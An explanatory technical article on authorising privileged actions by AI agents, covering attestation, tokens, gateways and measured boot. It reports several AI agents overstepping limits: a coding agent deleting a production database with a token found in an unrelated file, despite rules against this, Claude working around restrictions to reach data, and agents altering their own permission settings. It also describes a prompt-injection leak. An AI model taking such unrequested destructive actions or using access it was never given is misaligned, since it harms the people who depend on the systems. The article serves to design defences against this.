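# Attestation and verified identity for authorising privileged actions by AI agents

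## Privileged actions, agents and the authority that permits them

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and the tools it can call, such as a command line or a cloud provider's programming interface. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, and increasingly to run the systems that host it. Some of the actions an agent can take are privileged, meaning that they can damage or reconfigure a live system. Examples include deployments, permission changes and deletions. A component called the authority decides whether each privileged action may run, and holds or issues the credential the action needs. The authority is usually ordinary software, and the rest of the system has no independent way to check it. Attestation and verified identity are ways to provide that check. In attestation, hardware or a cloud provider signs evidence of which code a machine started.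 Verified identity uses cryptographic credentials to establish which automated job or person is behind a request.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026 (the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date), a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes away from customers. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider.

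The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It looked for a credential, found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on.

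Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway's interface did not check the token's intended purpose. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account from the following days, Abdelwahab explains that the caller authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. This applied equally to a person at a command line, an automated deployment job and the agent. The interface did not ask for confirmation or check whether the volume belonged to staging or production. Railway's web dashboard, by contrast, held every deletion for 48 hours so that the customer could undo it.

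Railway knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, another customer had reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same call while repairing a database that would not start. A Railway employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The customer mentions no AI agent. People could make the same mistake, only more slowly than an agent.

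Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters arrived to collect cars that no system had a record of. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) suggests that the recovery was complete.

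Crane reported that the backups were destroyed along with the volume, and pointed to a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab, however, writes that the deletion cascaded through Railway's records and made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies off site, but does not say which copy was used in the recovery. Either way, the customer spent a weekend without a usable recent copy and could not have known that one existed.

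Railway then changed its interface so that deletions sent to it wait 48 hours, as on the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make the reach of each token clearer. Crane complained that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, limited to a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, and that this one happened to have account-wide access. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit *where* a caller may act, while Crane wanted a limit on *what* the caller may do, so that a token for domains could change only domains. After the incident, a customer still wished for scoped keys in the forum thread that sungkhum opened, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

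The delay is a good change, but it only gives people two days after the decision to notice that the authority should have refused. That helps with deletions but does little for an action that takes effect at once, such as a permission change that exposes data. Companies also can't always recover everything an agent deletes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season.

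Much of the public attention went to the explanation the agent gave when Crane asked for one. The agent listed the rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that the volume belonged only to staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier output, though this one may be accurate. The more useful fact is that the deletion happened despite written instructions against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules must be enforced outside the prompt, in the programming interface, the token system and the code that carries out destructive operations.

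In the PocketOS case, the token was the credential, the production database was the system at risk, and deleting its volume was the privileged action. Railway's interface was both the authority and the enforcement point, the place on the path to the database where software lets a request through or stops it. These two roles can be separate, with one service deciding and issuing a credential and another refusing every request that arrives without it.

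### Four questions about one request

A request to delete a volume raises four separate questions, and systems often treat an answer to one as an answer to the rest.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder whose vocabulary engineers still use, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person, or some other outside party, making a request. It calls the entity that receives permissions a principal and treats it as the unit of accountability. Railway's interface authenticated the request and identified the principal as Crane's account. The token carried no information about which program was using the account or whether anyone had given that program the token.

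Authorisation determines whether the requester may perform an action. Railway's rules permitted this one because the token covered everything in the account. Crane intended to allow only domain changes and would have refused, but an authority can apply only the rules it has been given, and no rule expressed that intention.

Attestation shows what code a machine is running, using signed evidence from hardware or a cloud provider about what the machine started. This evidence relies on measured boot, in which the machine records a hash of each piece of software as it loads. Attestation would not have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS database. By Railway's own account, its interface was working as designed, so the deletion would have happened even with perfect evidence of what code was running. Attestation is worth using when somebody may have altered the authority, or when an outsider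 has to rely on an authority that someone else operates.

Approval means that a person agreed to the specific action. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has an old, now-forgotten term for this idea, "prescript". It is a rule that callers must follow before they gain access, and it allows for human judgement about whether access is needed. Nobody approved the PocketOS deletion. Crane had authorised an agent to work on staging and had at some point created a token, but neither amounts to agreeing that this volume should be deleted. Crane now asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name is a poor fit because an agent can do it as easily as a person can, so the confirmation has to go through a channel the agent does not control.

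People most often confuse the first question with the last. A developer signs in once, and every request from that session counts as the developer's wish for the rest of the day. This shortcut was tolerable when a person typed each command. When an agent is using the session, the sign-in still shows the authority whose session it is, but not whether that person has seen the request.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

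All the evidence that later sections discuss comes from a few cryptographic building blocks.

A hash function turns content of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same content always gives the same digest, changing any byte gives a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct two different pieces of content with the same digest. The digest can therefore stand in for the content. If it covers the words of a deletion request and the identifier of the volume, then replacing a staging volume's identifier with a production volume's changes the digest. But anyone can compute a hash, because it involves no secret, so matching digests show that two pieces of content are the same but not who produced them.

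A digital signature uses a private key *sk*, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may hold. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. This is strong evidence of which key was used and what was signed, but it doesn't show that the key's owner read the message or that the key had not been stolen. It also doesn't show when the message was signed, and a recorded signature still verifies a month later. Protocols therefore have the signer include an expiry time or a fresh random number (a challenge) sent by the verifier.

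The verifier also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given name or device. The issuer's own key may come with a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up to a root key that the verifier installed beforehand. The verifier checks each signature in this certificate chain until it reaches the root. For example, a processor's signing key might lead through an intermediate certificate to the manufacturer's root. The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer and every issuer in between, but it can recognise millions of devices while storing one root key.

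A token is a string that a caller sends with a request to show that it has permission. The PocketOS token was long-lived, and it was a bearer token, meaning that anyone who held it could use it. A short-lived token carries an expiry time, typically minutes or hours away, after which the enforcement point rejects it. The issuer often signs such a token and records in it who the caller is and what the token permits. If tokens for domain changes had expired after an hour, the one in the forgotten file would very probably have been useless by that Friday. Expiry does not stop an agent that can obtain a new token at any time.

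Railway already offered a better option, a server for the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The server issues short-lived tokens after the user chooses workspaces and projects in a browser, and it leaves none on disk. It offers only predefined tools, which limits the operations an agent can call through it. But an agent can still use a permitted operation on the wrong target, or use a more powerful token it finds in a nearby file, which is how the April deletion happened. The predefined tools therefore don't support Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue there.

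### What computer security had already worked out

These difficulties predate language models. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study found that commercial systems could not support this securely. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls limited the effects of accidents and errors, but a hostile user with programming access could take over the operating system. Anderson saw little hope of adding security afterwards. Testing could not prove a system secure either. Every known team hired to attack a system had succeeded so far, and a team's failure would have shown only that it had not found a flaw.

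The lasting idea from that study is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach a protected object. It must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to examine completely. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, separates the rules about who may do what from the reference monitor that enforces them. Railway's 48-hour delay failed the first condition because it was part of the dashboard rather than the deletion itself, so callers could bypass it by using the API. The tampering condition is the one relevant to attestation, because an authority that an administrator can quietly rewrite fails it, however good its rules.

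Saltzer and Schroeder turned such experience into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings, not absolute rules. One is least privilege, which says that every program should have only the permissions its job requires. The domain token clearly violates it. Another, fail-safe defaults, makes refusal the default, because a wrong refusal soon draws complaints while a wrong permission can go unnoticed for years. The most important for approvals is separation of privilege, which they credit to R. Needham. They argue that a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank deposit box, is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. This benefit depends entirely on keeping the keys apart, so it is lost when two tokens are stored in the same folder.

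In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that it should use its own permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. The company first added a command for switching between the two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and permits its use. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user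 without one for the billing file could not have caused the damage.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells security software, predicts many more such deputies as agents spread. The PocketOS agent fits the description only loosely, because it combined a task from one source with a permission from another but nobody tricked it. The comparison applies more directly to an authority that holds a powerful credential and acts on an agent's requests. Like the compiler, the authority needs some way to distinguish what the requester may do from what the authority itself can do.

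Privilege separation means splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input does not hold the powers of the part that acts. It is different from Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, despite the similar name. The standard example is OpenSSH, the program that most administrators use to log in to remote machines. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided its server in two. An unprivileged process handles everything that arrives from the network and sends requests to a small privileged process, the monitor, when it needs something that requires special rights. The monitor checks each request against a list of those valid at the current stage of the login, and shuts down if the request is not on the list. The monitor also holds the server's private key. The unprivileged process can request a signature on a hash of the connection's opening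 messages, but has no access to the key.

To make the split, Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and login time rose only from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. Counting the libraries, two thirds of the code now ran without special rights. They infer that about two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege, but acknowledge that this is a rough estimate. It assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Bugs that had already been found provide better evidence. The new design would have limited the damage from several serious ones, including a flaw in an outside compression library that no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have revealed. OpenSSH has since made the split mandatory.

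An agent and its authority can follow the same pattern, with the agent as the exposed part and the authority as the monitor. The PocketOS case shows that this separation is not enough by itself. Railway's interface was already a separate program on machines the agent did not control, and the agent never had direct control of the storage. But the agent sent a well-formed request with a valid token, and the request was on the list of those the interface allowed.

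## What an authority made only of software can guarantee

Railway's interface is a software-only authority, which means its integrity depends on ordinary programs, accounts and logs, with no outside proof of what code is running or who approved an action. Such an authority can still use cryptography to encrypt its connections, verify signed tokens and sign its own log. It counts as software-only because all the evidence about its behaviour comes from the company that runs it, and that company could produce the same evidence after changing the code or inventing an approval.

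The authority therefore guarantees that every privileged action that went through it was one its rules allowed, but only as long as certain machines, people and files remain trustworthy. How much must be trusted depends mainly on how well the authority is separated from the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) offers a useful way to measure this separation by listing what is within an agent's reach: its memory, every tool it can call, every channel it can read or write (including the chat with its user), the machine it runs on and any credential kept there. If control of those things is enough to answer or alter an approval, the approval gives no protection against a compromised agent. The threat model, the list of parties a design has to withstand, should include the agent even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model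 actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude sometimes worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee.

### Four places to put the decision

An instruction in the prompt, such as a rule against destructive commands, is as close to the agent as a control can get, but it is not strictly an authority, because nothing outside the model blocks the action. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges common agent defences by Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor and finds that rules in the system prompt fail all three. The model may not follow a rule, so the rule does not stop every attempt. The rule arrives in the same input as the files and web pages the agent reads, so text planted in them can override it. And nobody can determine in advance, by examining the neural network, what effect the rule will have. The PocketOS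 agent had such rules. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions and that deterministic code outside the model should make the final decision.

The next arrangement, familiar to most developers, is a permission prompt inside the agent's own program. The agent proposes a command, the program pauses and displays it, and the command runs if the user agrees. Code enforces the pause, so the check works as long as that code and its settings stay intact. But the program usually runs under the same user account as the commands it is meant to control. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found restrictions that covered only some tools, as well as settings and session records that agents could alter in permissive modes. Oswal and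 Cadeddu (2026), who build agent governance software at Aurite AI, add in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that the check also has an organisational weakness, because the same team changes both it and the agent in the same deployment, under the same pressure.

The authority can run as a separate process on the same machine, under its own user account, as in the design Provos and colleagues built for OpenSSH. The operating system then keeps the agent out of the authority's memory and files. This protection fails if anyone gains administrator rights, which a developer normally has on a laptop and may pass on to the agent. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature, so an authority on the same machine may be unable to tell the agent from malicious software running under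 the agent's account.

A gateway on another host, or in another cloud account, is the most distant form. The agent holds no production credential. It sends the gateway a request that names the operation and the target, and the gateway checks both against its rules before using its own credential to act. Somebody who takes over the agent's machine can send bad requests but cannot change the rules or copy the credential. The gateway has to examine the details of each request because, as Oswal and Cadeddu note, permission to reach a payments interface does not determine which payments an agent may make. They also acknowledge that the gateway delays every request and that an outage stops the agents' work, because the gateway refuses whenever it cannot decide.

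Separating the authority from the agent on the network gives little protection if the agent's permissions still let it change the authority. For example, a coding agent that can merge changes into the repository from which the company deploys its gateway can change the authority's code without accessing the authority's host.

The table sets out what has to remain trustworthy in each arrangement before a decision counts for anything.

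| Form | Host | Administrator | Stored approval | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The agent's machine, and the model has to comply | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Nothing beyond the conversation | The agent's own transcript |
| Permission prompt in the agent's process | The agent's machine, program and settings | Anyone who can change those settings, sometimes including the agent | A flag in the agent's saved state | The agent's own transcript |
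| Separate process on the same host | The operating system that keeps the two accounts apart | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | A file or database under the authority's account | A file under the authority's account |
| Gateway on another host or in another cloud account | The gateway's host, but not the agent's | The gateway's administrators, and anyone who can deploy new code to it | The gateway's database | The gateway's log, or a copy in an account its administrators cannot change |

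### How agents' credentials fail

Even a remote gateway is useless if the agent can reach a credential that works without it, as it could at PocketOS. Ganesan examines five security incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials and identifies four classes of failure.

Ambient bearer secrets are credentials that any nearby program can read and that work from anywhere. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any local process could read the tokens and keys on disk. Secrets kept off the disk can also be exposed. Many programs receive their keys in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Li and colleagues confirmed that under all three coding agents, one process could read the environment variables of another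 process belonging to the same user.

In-agent controls are safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to constrain. Content that subverts the agent can therefore subvert the safeguards too, and Ganesan cites a series of flaws in coding agents that had this cause.

Over-broad scope means a credential permits far more than the task requires and lasts far longer. In another 2025 incident, a malicious issue filed in a public project led an agent to publish private material. The agent needed no further permission because one token covered every repository the user could access.

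Missing attribution means that a service cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's, and that nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that when an agent borrows a person's credential, every later log shows the person. Missing attribution matters most when somebody has to work out afterwards what happened. None of the five root causes that Ganesan lists concerns attribution, so the incidents are less direct evidence for this class than for the others.

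Running a gateway on another host puts the controls outside the agent, and the secrets too if the company removes every other credential from the agent's machine. The gateway does not by itself fix rules that allow too much or a log that records only a shared account.

Ganesan reports that 88% of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require credentials, and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived bearer tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a protocol that lets a service issue short-lived tokens with limited permissions.

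These figures come from Skverer (2025). *State of MCP Server Security 2025* is a study by Astrix, a company that sells credential management and released a tool for the problem with the results. Skverer downloaded the README file, the introductory description, of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify each repository from that file alone, without its code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 that Ganesan reports. The model could not determine the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. The shares are therefore rough, and they are also more than a year old, but static secrets would remain well ahead even if every undetermined server used OAuth.

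Skverer found that 79% of servers took API keys from environment variables. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes the same practice in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, where the values often come from a configuration file. The reason it gives is that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth. Ganesan reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

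### Approvals in ten agent runtimes

Approval is usually a feature of the agent runtime, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and pauses when a person has to decide. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They wrote small programs to test nine of them, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK, and replaced the model with a script so that the results depended only on the runtime. They assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its released code. One of the ten, smolagents, has no built-in approval step.

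In four of the eight runtimes where the action a person approved could be compared with the action that ran, the two could differ. None of the seven runtimes that could be tested for a limit on approval requests restricted how many an agent could make in a run.

None of the ten produces an approval record that a third party can verify. They store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's saved state, in effect a field set to "true". The flag doesn't record who gave the approval, and it would look the same if a bug or an administrator had set it.

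This last finding is a judgement based on source code and documentation, because no experiment could settle it. Kodathala and colleagues leave such judgements out of their counts. The finding also describes what each runtime provides by default. A careful team can close several of the gaps by giving every approval a single-use number and resuming paused work only from a service it trusts. The audit does not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, all proprietary and widely used, so its results may not apply to them.

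### The case for software-only controls

An experienced administrator could accept all of this and still see no need for special hardware or signed approvals. The administrator could instead keep production in a separate cloud account, so that test credentials do not work there, and limit each token to the operations its job requires. They could also delay deletions by a day or two and store backups under an account that the agent's credentials cannot access. Cloud customers can set up all four controls today, and the controls work whether the bad request came from a confused model, a planted instruction or a tired person.

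The published accidents are largely consistent with this. At PocketOS, a token limited to domains would have stopped the deletion, and a delay or a backup the customer could reach would have made it a nuisance. Separate accounts are less certain to have helped there, because a token for managing live web domains might well have belonged to the production account. A delay alone would have been enough for the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand. Separate accounts would probably have stopped the agent Antipov describes, which mistook production for a test environment. None of these reports includes an altered authority or a forged approval.

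Ganesan's five incidents, mostly attacks, also suggest that software can provide much of the protection. A token limited to one repository would have contained the leak of private code. Shai-Hulud, a worm that used developers' stolen tokens to publish copies of itself in their packages, would have had less to steal if publishing tokens had been short-lived. Ganesan proposes the Agent Authenticator, a service that would keep agents' keys in secure hardware, but estimates that the hardware would have helped in only two of the five incidents. The rest of the protection would have come from narrower permissions, secrets kept away from the agent and checks outside its process, all of which ordinary software can provide. These estimates are judgements about a design that nobody has fully built, but Ganesan is arguing for hardware and so has little reason to understate its contribution.

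Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues also support this side. Asking for approval on a second device brought no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. However, the approvers were simulations and language models, and a confirmation on the agent's machine offers no independent protection once an attacker has taken over that machine.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main measure of an action's risk, and that a system should require more confidence before allowing an action with more permanent effects. On that view, a company that makes most operations reversible can keep its strictest approvals for the few that aren't. Li and colleagues put rollback among the most urgent gaps in today's agents, and note that nobody has settled what it should mean for an effect that has already left the agent's environment, such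 as a sent email.

Refusing an action can also cause harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe a person whose agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and then receives an excessive demand for personal data from the letting agency's agent. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the person loses the deposit. An authority that halts a database migration halfway could also harm a company, so the rules need to cover how to undo completed steps as well as when to stop.

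These controls would probably have prevented most of the known accidents, or at least most of the damage. But this conclusion rests on a handful of published cases, which are skewed towards failures that companies notice at once, such as the loss of a database. A company may never notice an authority that somebody quietly altered, or an approval that nobody gave, because the logs would look normal.

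### What an outsider cannot check

Suppose an auditor, or a customer whose records have disappeared, wants to check whether a deletion was legitimate. The company provides the gateway's source code, the rule that permitted the deletion and a log entry with the approver's name. Even if all three are genuine, the auditor or customer still has to take the company's word on two points.

An authority made only of software cannot prove to an outsider which code made a decision. Even if the source code is flawless, the gateway may have been running something else at the time. An administrator could have deployed another version for ten minutes and then restored the original, and the deployment history would reveal this only if the same administrator could not edit it. Asking the gateway for a hash of its own code does not help, since an altered program can return the hash of the original. Meeting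 the reference monitor conditions does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues judge that a host sandbox, which confines everything the agent runs, can meet all three, but their test of verifiability is whether people can check a policy in advance. An outsider would still not know whether the copy in use was the one that had been checked.

The authority's log also can't prove who approved an action, because the person named in an entry contributed nothing to it that anyone else can verify. Signing the log makes later changes easier to detect but doesn't solve this problem. Oswal and Cadeddu's system includes in each entry a hash that depends on the entries before it, and signs the entry with a key that never leaves a key-management service. Customers can export the log and check it with an independent tool. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the database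 and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again, although anyone holding an earlier export could show that it had changed. An entry that was false from the start would pass every check. The signature would be evidence about the approver only if the approver, not the operator, controlled the key.

Many companies can accept both gaps. If the same people run the authority, own the data and bear the loss, they have little need to prove anything to one another. After a break-in, though, they have no more reason than the auditor to trust their own gateway and its log until they know which accounts the intruder used.

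## How a cloud or hardware provider attests a machine

Remote attestation gives an outsider evidence of which code a gateway is running. The evidence comes from a component that the machine's administrators cannot reprogram, such as a security chip or the layer of a cloud provider's host beneath the customer's software. If an administrator runs a different version of the gateway's program for ten minutes and then restores the original, evidence from those ten minutes will show the change, provided that the measurements cover the program. Evidence from an hour later will show only the original, so the outsider also needs to know when the machine produced the evidence.

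### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the vocabulary that engineers commonly use for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. The document names the parties and the messages between them but does not specify a protocol.

The *attester* is the machine being checked. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself such as the hashes of the programs it started. The *verifier* checks the evidence against *reference values*, the hashes that approved software should produce, and issues an attestation result. The *relying party* uses that result to decide, for example, whether to give the machine a key. The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that machines of this kind measure their software and sign the evidence correctly.

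For a gateway that authorises deletions, the attester is the gateway's machine and the endorser is the cloud provider or the chip maker. The team that builds the gateway normally supplies the reference values. The relying party could be a key service, a customer or an auditor.

One organisation can take several roles, which is convenient but can remove the benefit of attestation. If the company that runs the gateway also runs the verifier and chooses the reference values, an auditor who receives only the result still has to trust the company. The auditor needs the evidence itself, and reference values that the company cannot secretly replace.

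Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends evidence directly to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to each relying party. In the background-check model, the machine sends evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when many services need the same answer, but the machine can keep presenting the result after its state has changed. Privileged actions such as deletions are usually rare enough for a relying party to run a background check for each one.

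### Measured boot

Evidence is worth little if the software it describes can edit it. Measured boot prevents this with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. The best-known example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds a machine's keys and records measurements of its firmware and other boot software. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, and the chip keeps measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. The registers that record the boot start at a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine starts. To add a measurement, the chip computes

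new register = H(old register || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The chip has no command for setting such a register to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it.

In a toy example, every measurement and register value is a two-digit number. The hash puts the register's current value in front of the new measurement to make a four-digit number, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. The machine measures its bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and gets 41. Dividing 0041 by 97 leaves 41, so the register now holds 41. The machine then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, and gets 58. Dividing 4158 by 97 leaves 84, so a verifier who expects this bootloader and kernel checks that the register holds 84.

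Now suppose somebody alters the bootloader, so that its measurement is 42. The register holds 42 after the first step. The kernel has not changed, but the remainder of 4258 is 87, so the final value no longer matches. The final value also depends on the order of measurement. If the machine measured the kernel before the original bootloader, the register would end at 21.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash is easy to defeat. The altered bootloader could record 55 for the kernel instead of 58, which would bring the register back to 84.

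Other components have to measure the software, because the TPM does not inspect it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel before starting it. A tampered bootloader therefore gets control only after its own hash is in the TPM's register. It can give false measurements for everything that follows, but it cannot remove that hash. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, which is a root of trust that the verifier accepts because the manufacturer vouches for it.

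A wrong final value shows that something changed but doesn't identify what. Machines therefore also keep an event log that lists each measurement in order. The verifier applies the formula to the listed measurements and checks that the result equals the value in the register. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because an edited log would no longer produce that value.

### What the machine signs

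The TPM holds an attestation key and uses it to sign the register values. The signed message is called a quote. In the notation used earlier, and with the verifier's random challenge now called a nonce, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(registers || nonce))

Without the nonce, an administrator could save a quote while the approved gateway was running and present it the next day from a machine running something else.

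Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this with records of what an AI agent had done. Sokolov used a software emulator of a TPM, with one register holding a stand-in for the model's hash. The signed data also included a hash of the action's outcome, together with the nonce. A fresh quote from the expected state passed. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was valid but the registers did not match the reference values. An old quote failed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome failed when Sokolov presented it with a genuine quote. The experiment confirms the protocol's logic, but an emulator cannot show how well a physical chip protects its key.

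Freshness can also be established without nonces. A machine could sign a timestamp, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments lack a trustworthy clock of their own. A central service could instead send out an identifier that all parties use until the next one arrives. Verifiers then don't have to track every nonce, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence look current.

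A nonce proves that the machine signed after the verifier sent the number, but not when the machine took the measurements. A quote signed in June by a server that last restarted in March still contains the hashes from March. The machine's state can also change a moment after signing. Birkholz and colleagues say that a protocol can only make the window for such changes small enough for the verifier to accept.

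### Where the certificate chain ends

The verifier must also know that the signing key belongs to a genuine machine, which a certificate chain from the endorser establishes. The chain's root belongs to AMD or Intel when their processors sign the evidence, and to Amazon Web Services (AWS) when its own hosts sign. This assurance depends on the process that put the attestation keys into the hardware, because somebody who obtained a key in the factory could forge evidence that passes every check.

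A valid chain and the right measurements do not show whose machine it is. Anyone with a copy of the gateway's image can start it on their own genuine hardware and get the same register values. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company has to check each device's identity as well, or store the keys of individual machines instead of the manufacturer's root.

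The same distinction matters for attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reports that researchers found a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The evidence about the software could be correct in such a case, so a client that sends secrets needs to establish which machine will receive them, as well as what software was started.

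### TPMs, Nitro and confidential virtual machines

Attestation products differ in how much of the software they measure and whether they also isolate it. An ordinary TPM only stores and signs measurements, so it does not stop an administrator from logging in or reading the machine's memory.

AWS offers two forms of attestation on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines (called instances). An instance can give part of its processor and memory to a Nitro Enclave, a separate virtual machine without a permanent disk, remote login or direct network access. According to Anjuna, a company that sells software for such environments, the enclave's measurements identify its content, the instance it belongs to and, optionally, the certificate that signed its image. The other form uses NitroTPM, which gives a whole instance the functions of a TPM. AWS made attestation with NitroTPM generally available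 on 23 September 2025. AWS (2025) acknowledged that until then customers could configure an instance to keep their own administrators out but could not verify that a given instance had that configuration.

The registers that matter most for NitroTPM are PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR4 records the boot programs, PCR7 the policy on which signed boot programs may run, and PCR12 the command line passed to the boot program. If the customer builds what AWS calls an Attestable AMI, a machine image designed for attestation, the hash in PCR4 can cover all the code the instance will execute, because the boot program contains hashes of what it may load next and loads nothing else. PCR0 and PCR1 would normally record the earliest boot code, but AWS controls that code and keeps both values constant so that it can update the code safely. Customers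 therefore can't use these two registers to verify the earliest boot code and have to trust AWS for it.

AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are processor features that run a whole virtual machine as a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates code from the rest of the machine and can attest to what that code is. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and protects it from the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one host. SEV-SNP measures the virtual machine's initial memory, which often contains only firmware. To cover the kernel and applications too, the builder has to put their hashes into that memory or add a virtual TPM. TDX also measures the initial memory, and has further registers that later boot stages can extend with more measurements.

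| Technology | What it measures | Where the certificate chain ends | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, bootloader and whatever later software adds | The TPM's manufacturer | The TPM's manufacturer, the maker of the first boot code and anyone with physical access |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, its parent instance and optionally the image's signing certificate | AWS | AWS, for both the host and the signature |
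| AWS NitroTPM | An instance's boot programs, their command line and the Secure Boot policy | AWS | AWS, including early boot code that the customer cannot check |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory | AMD | AMD, and whoever has physical control of the server |
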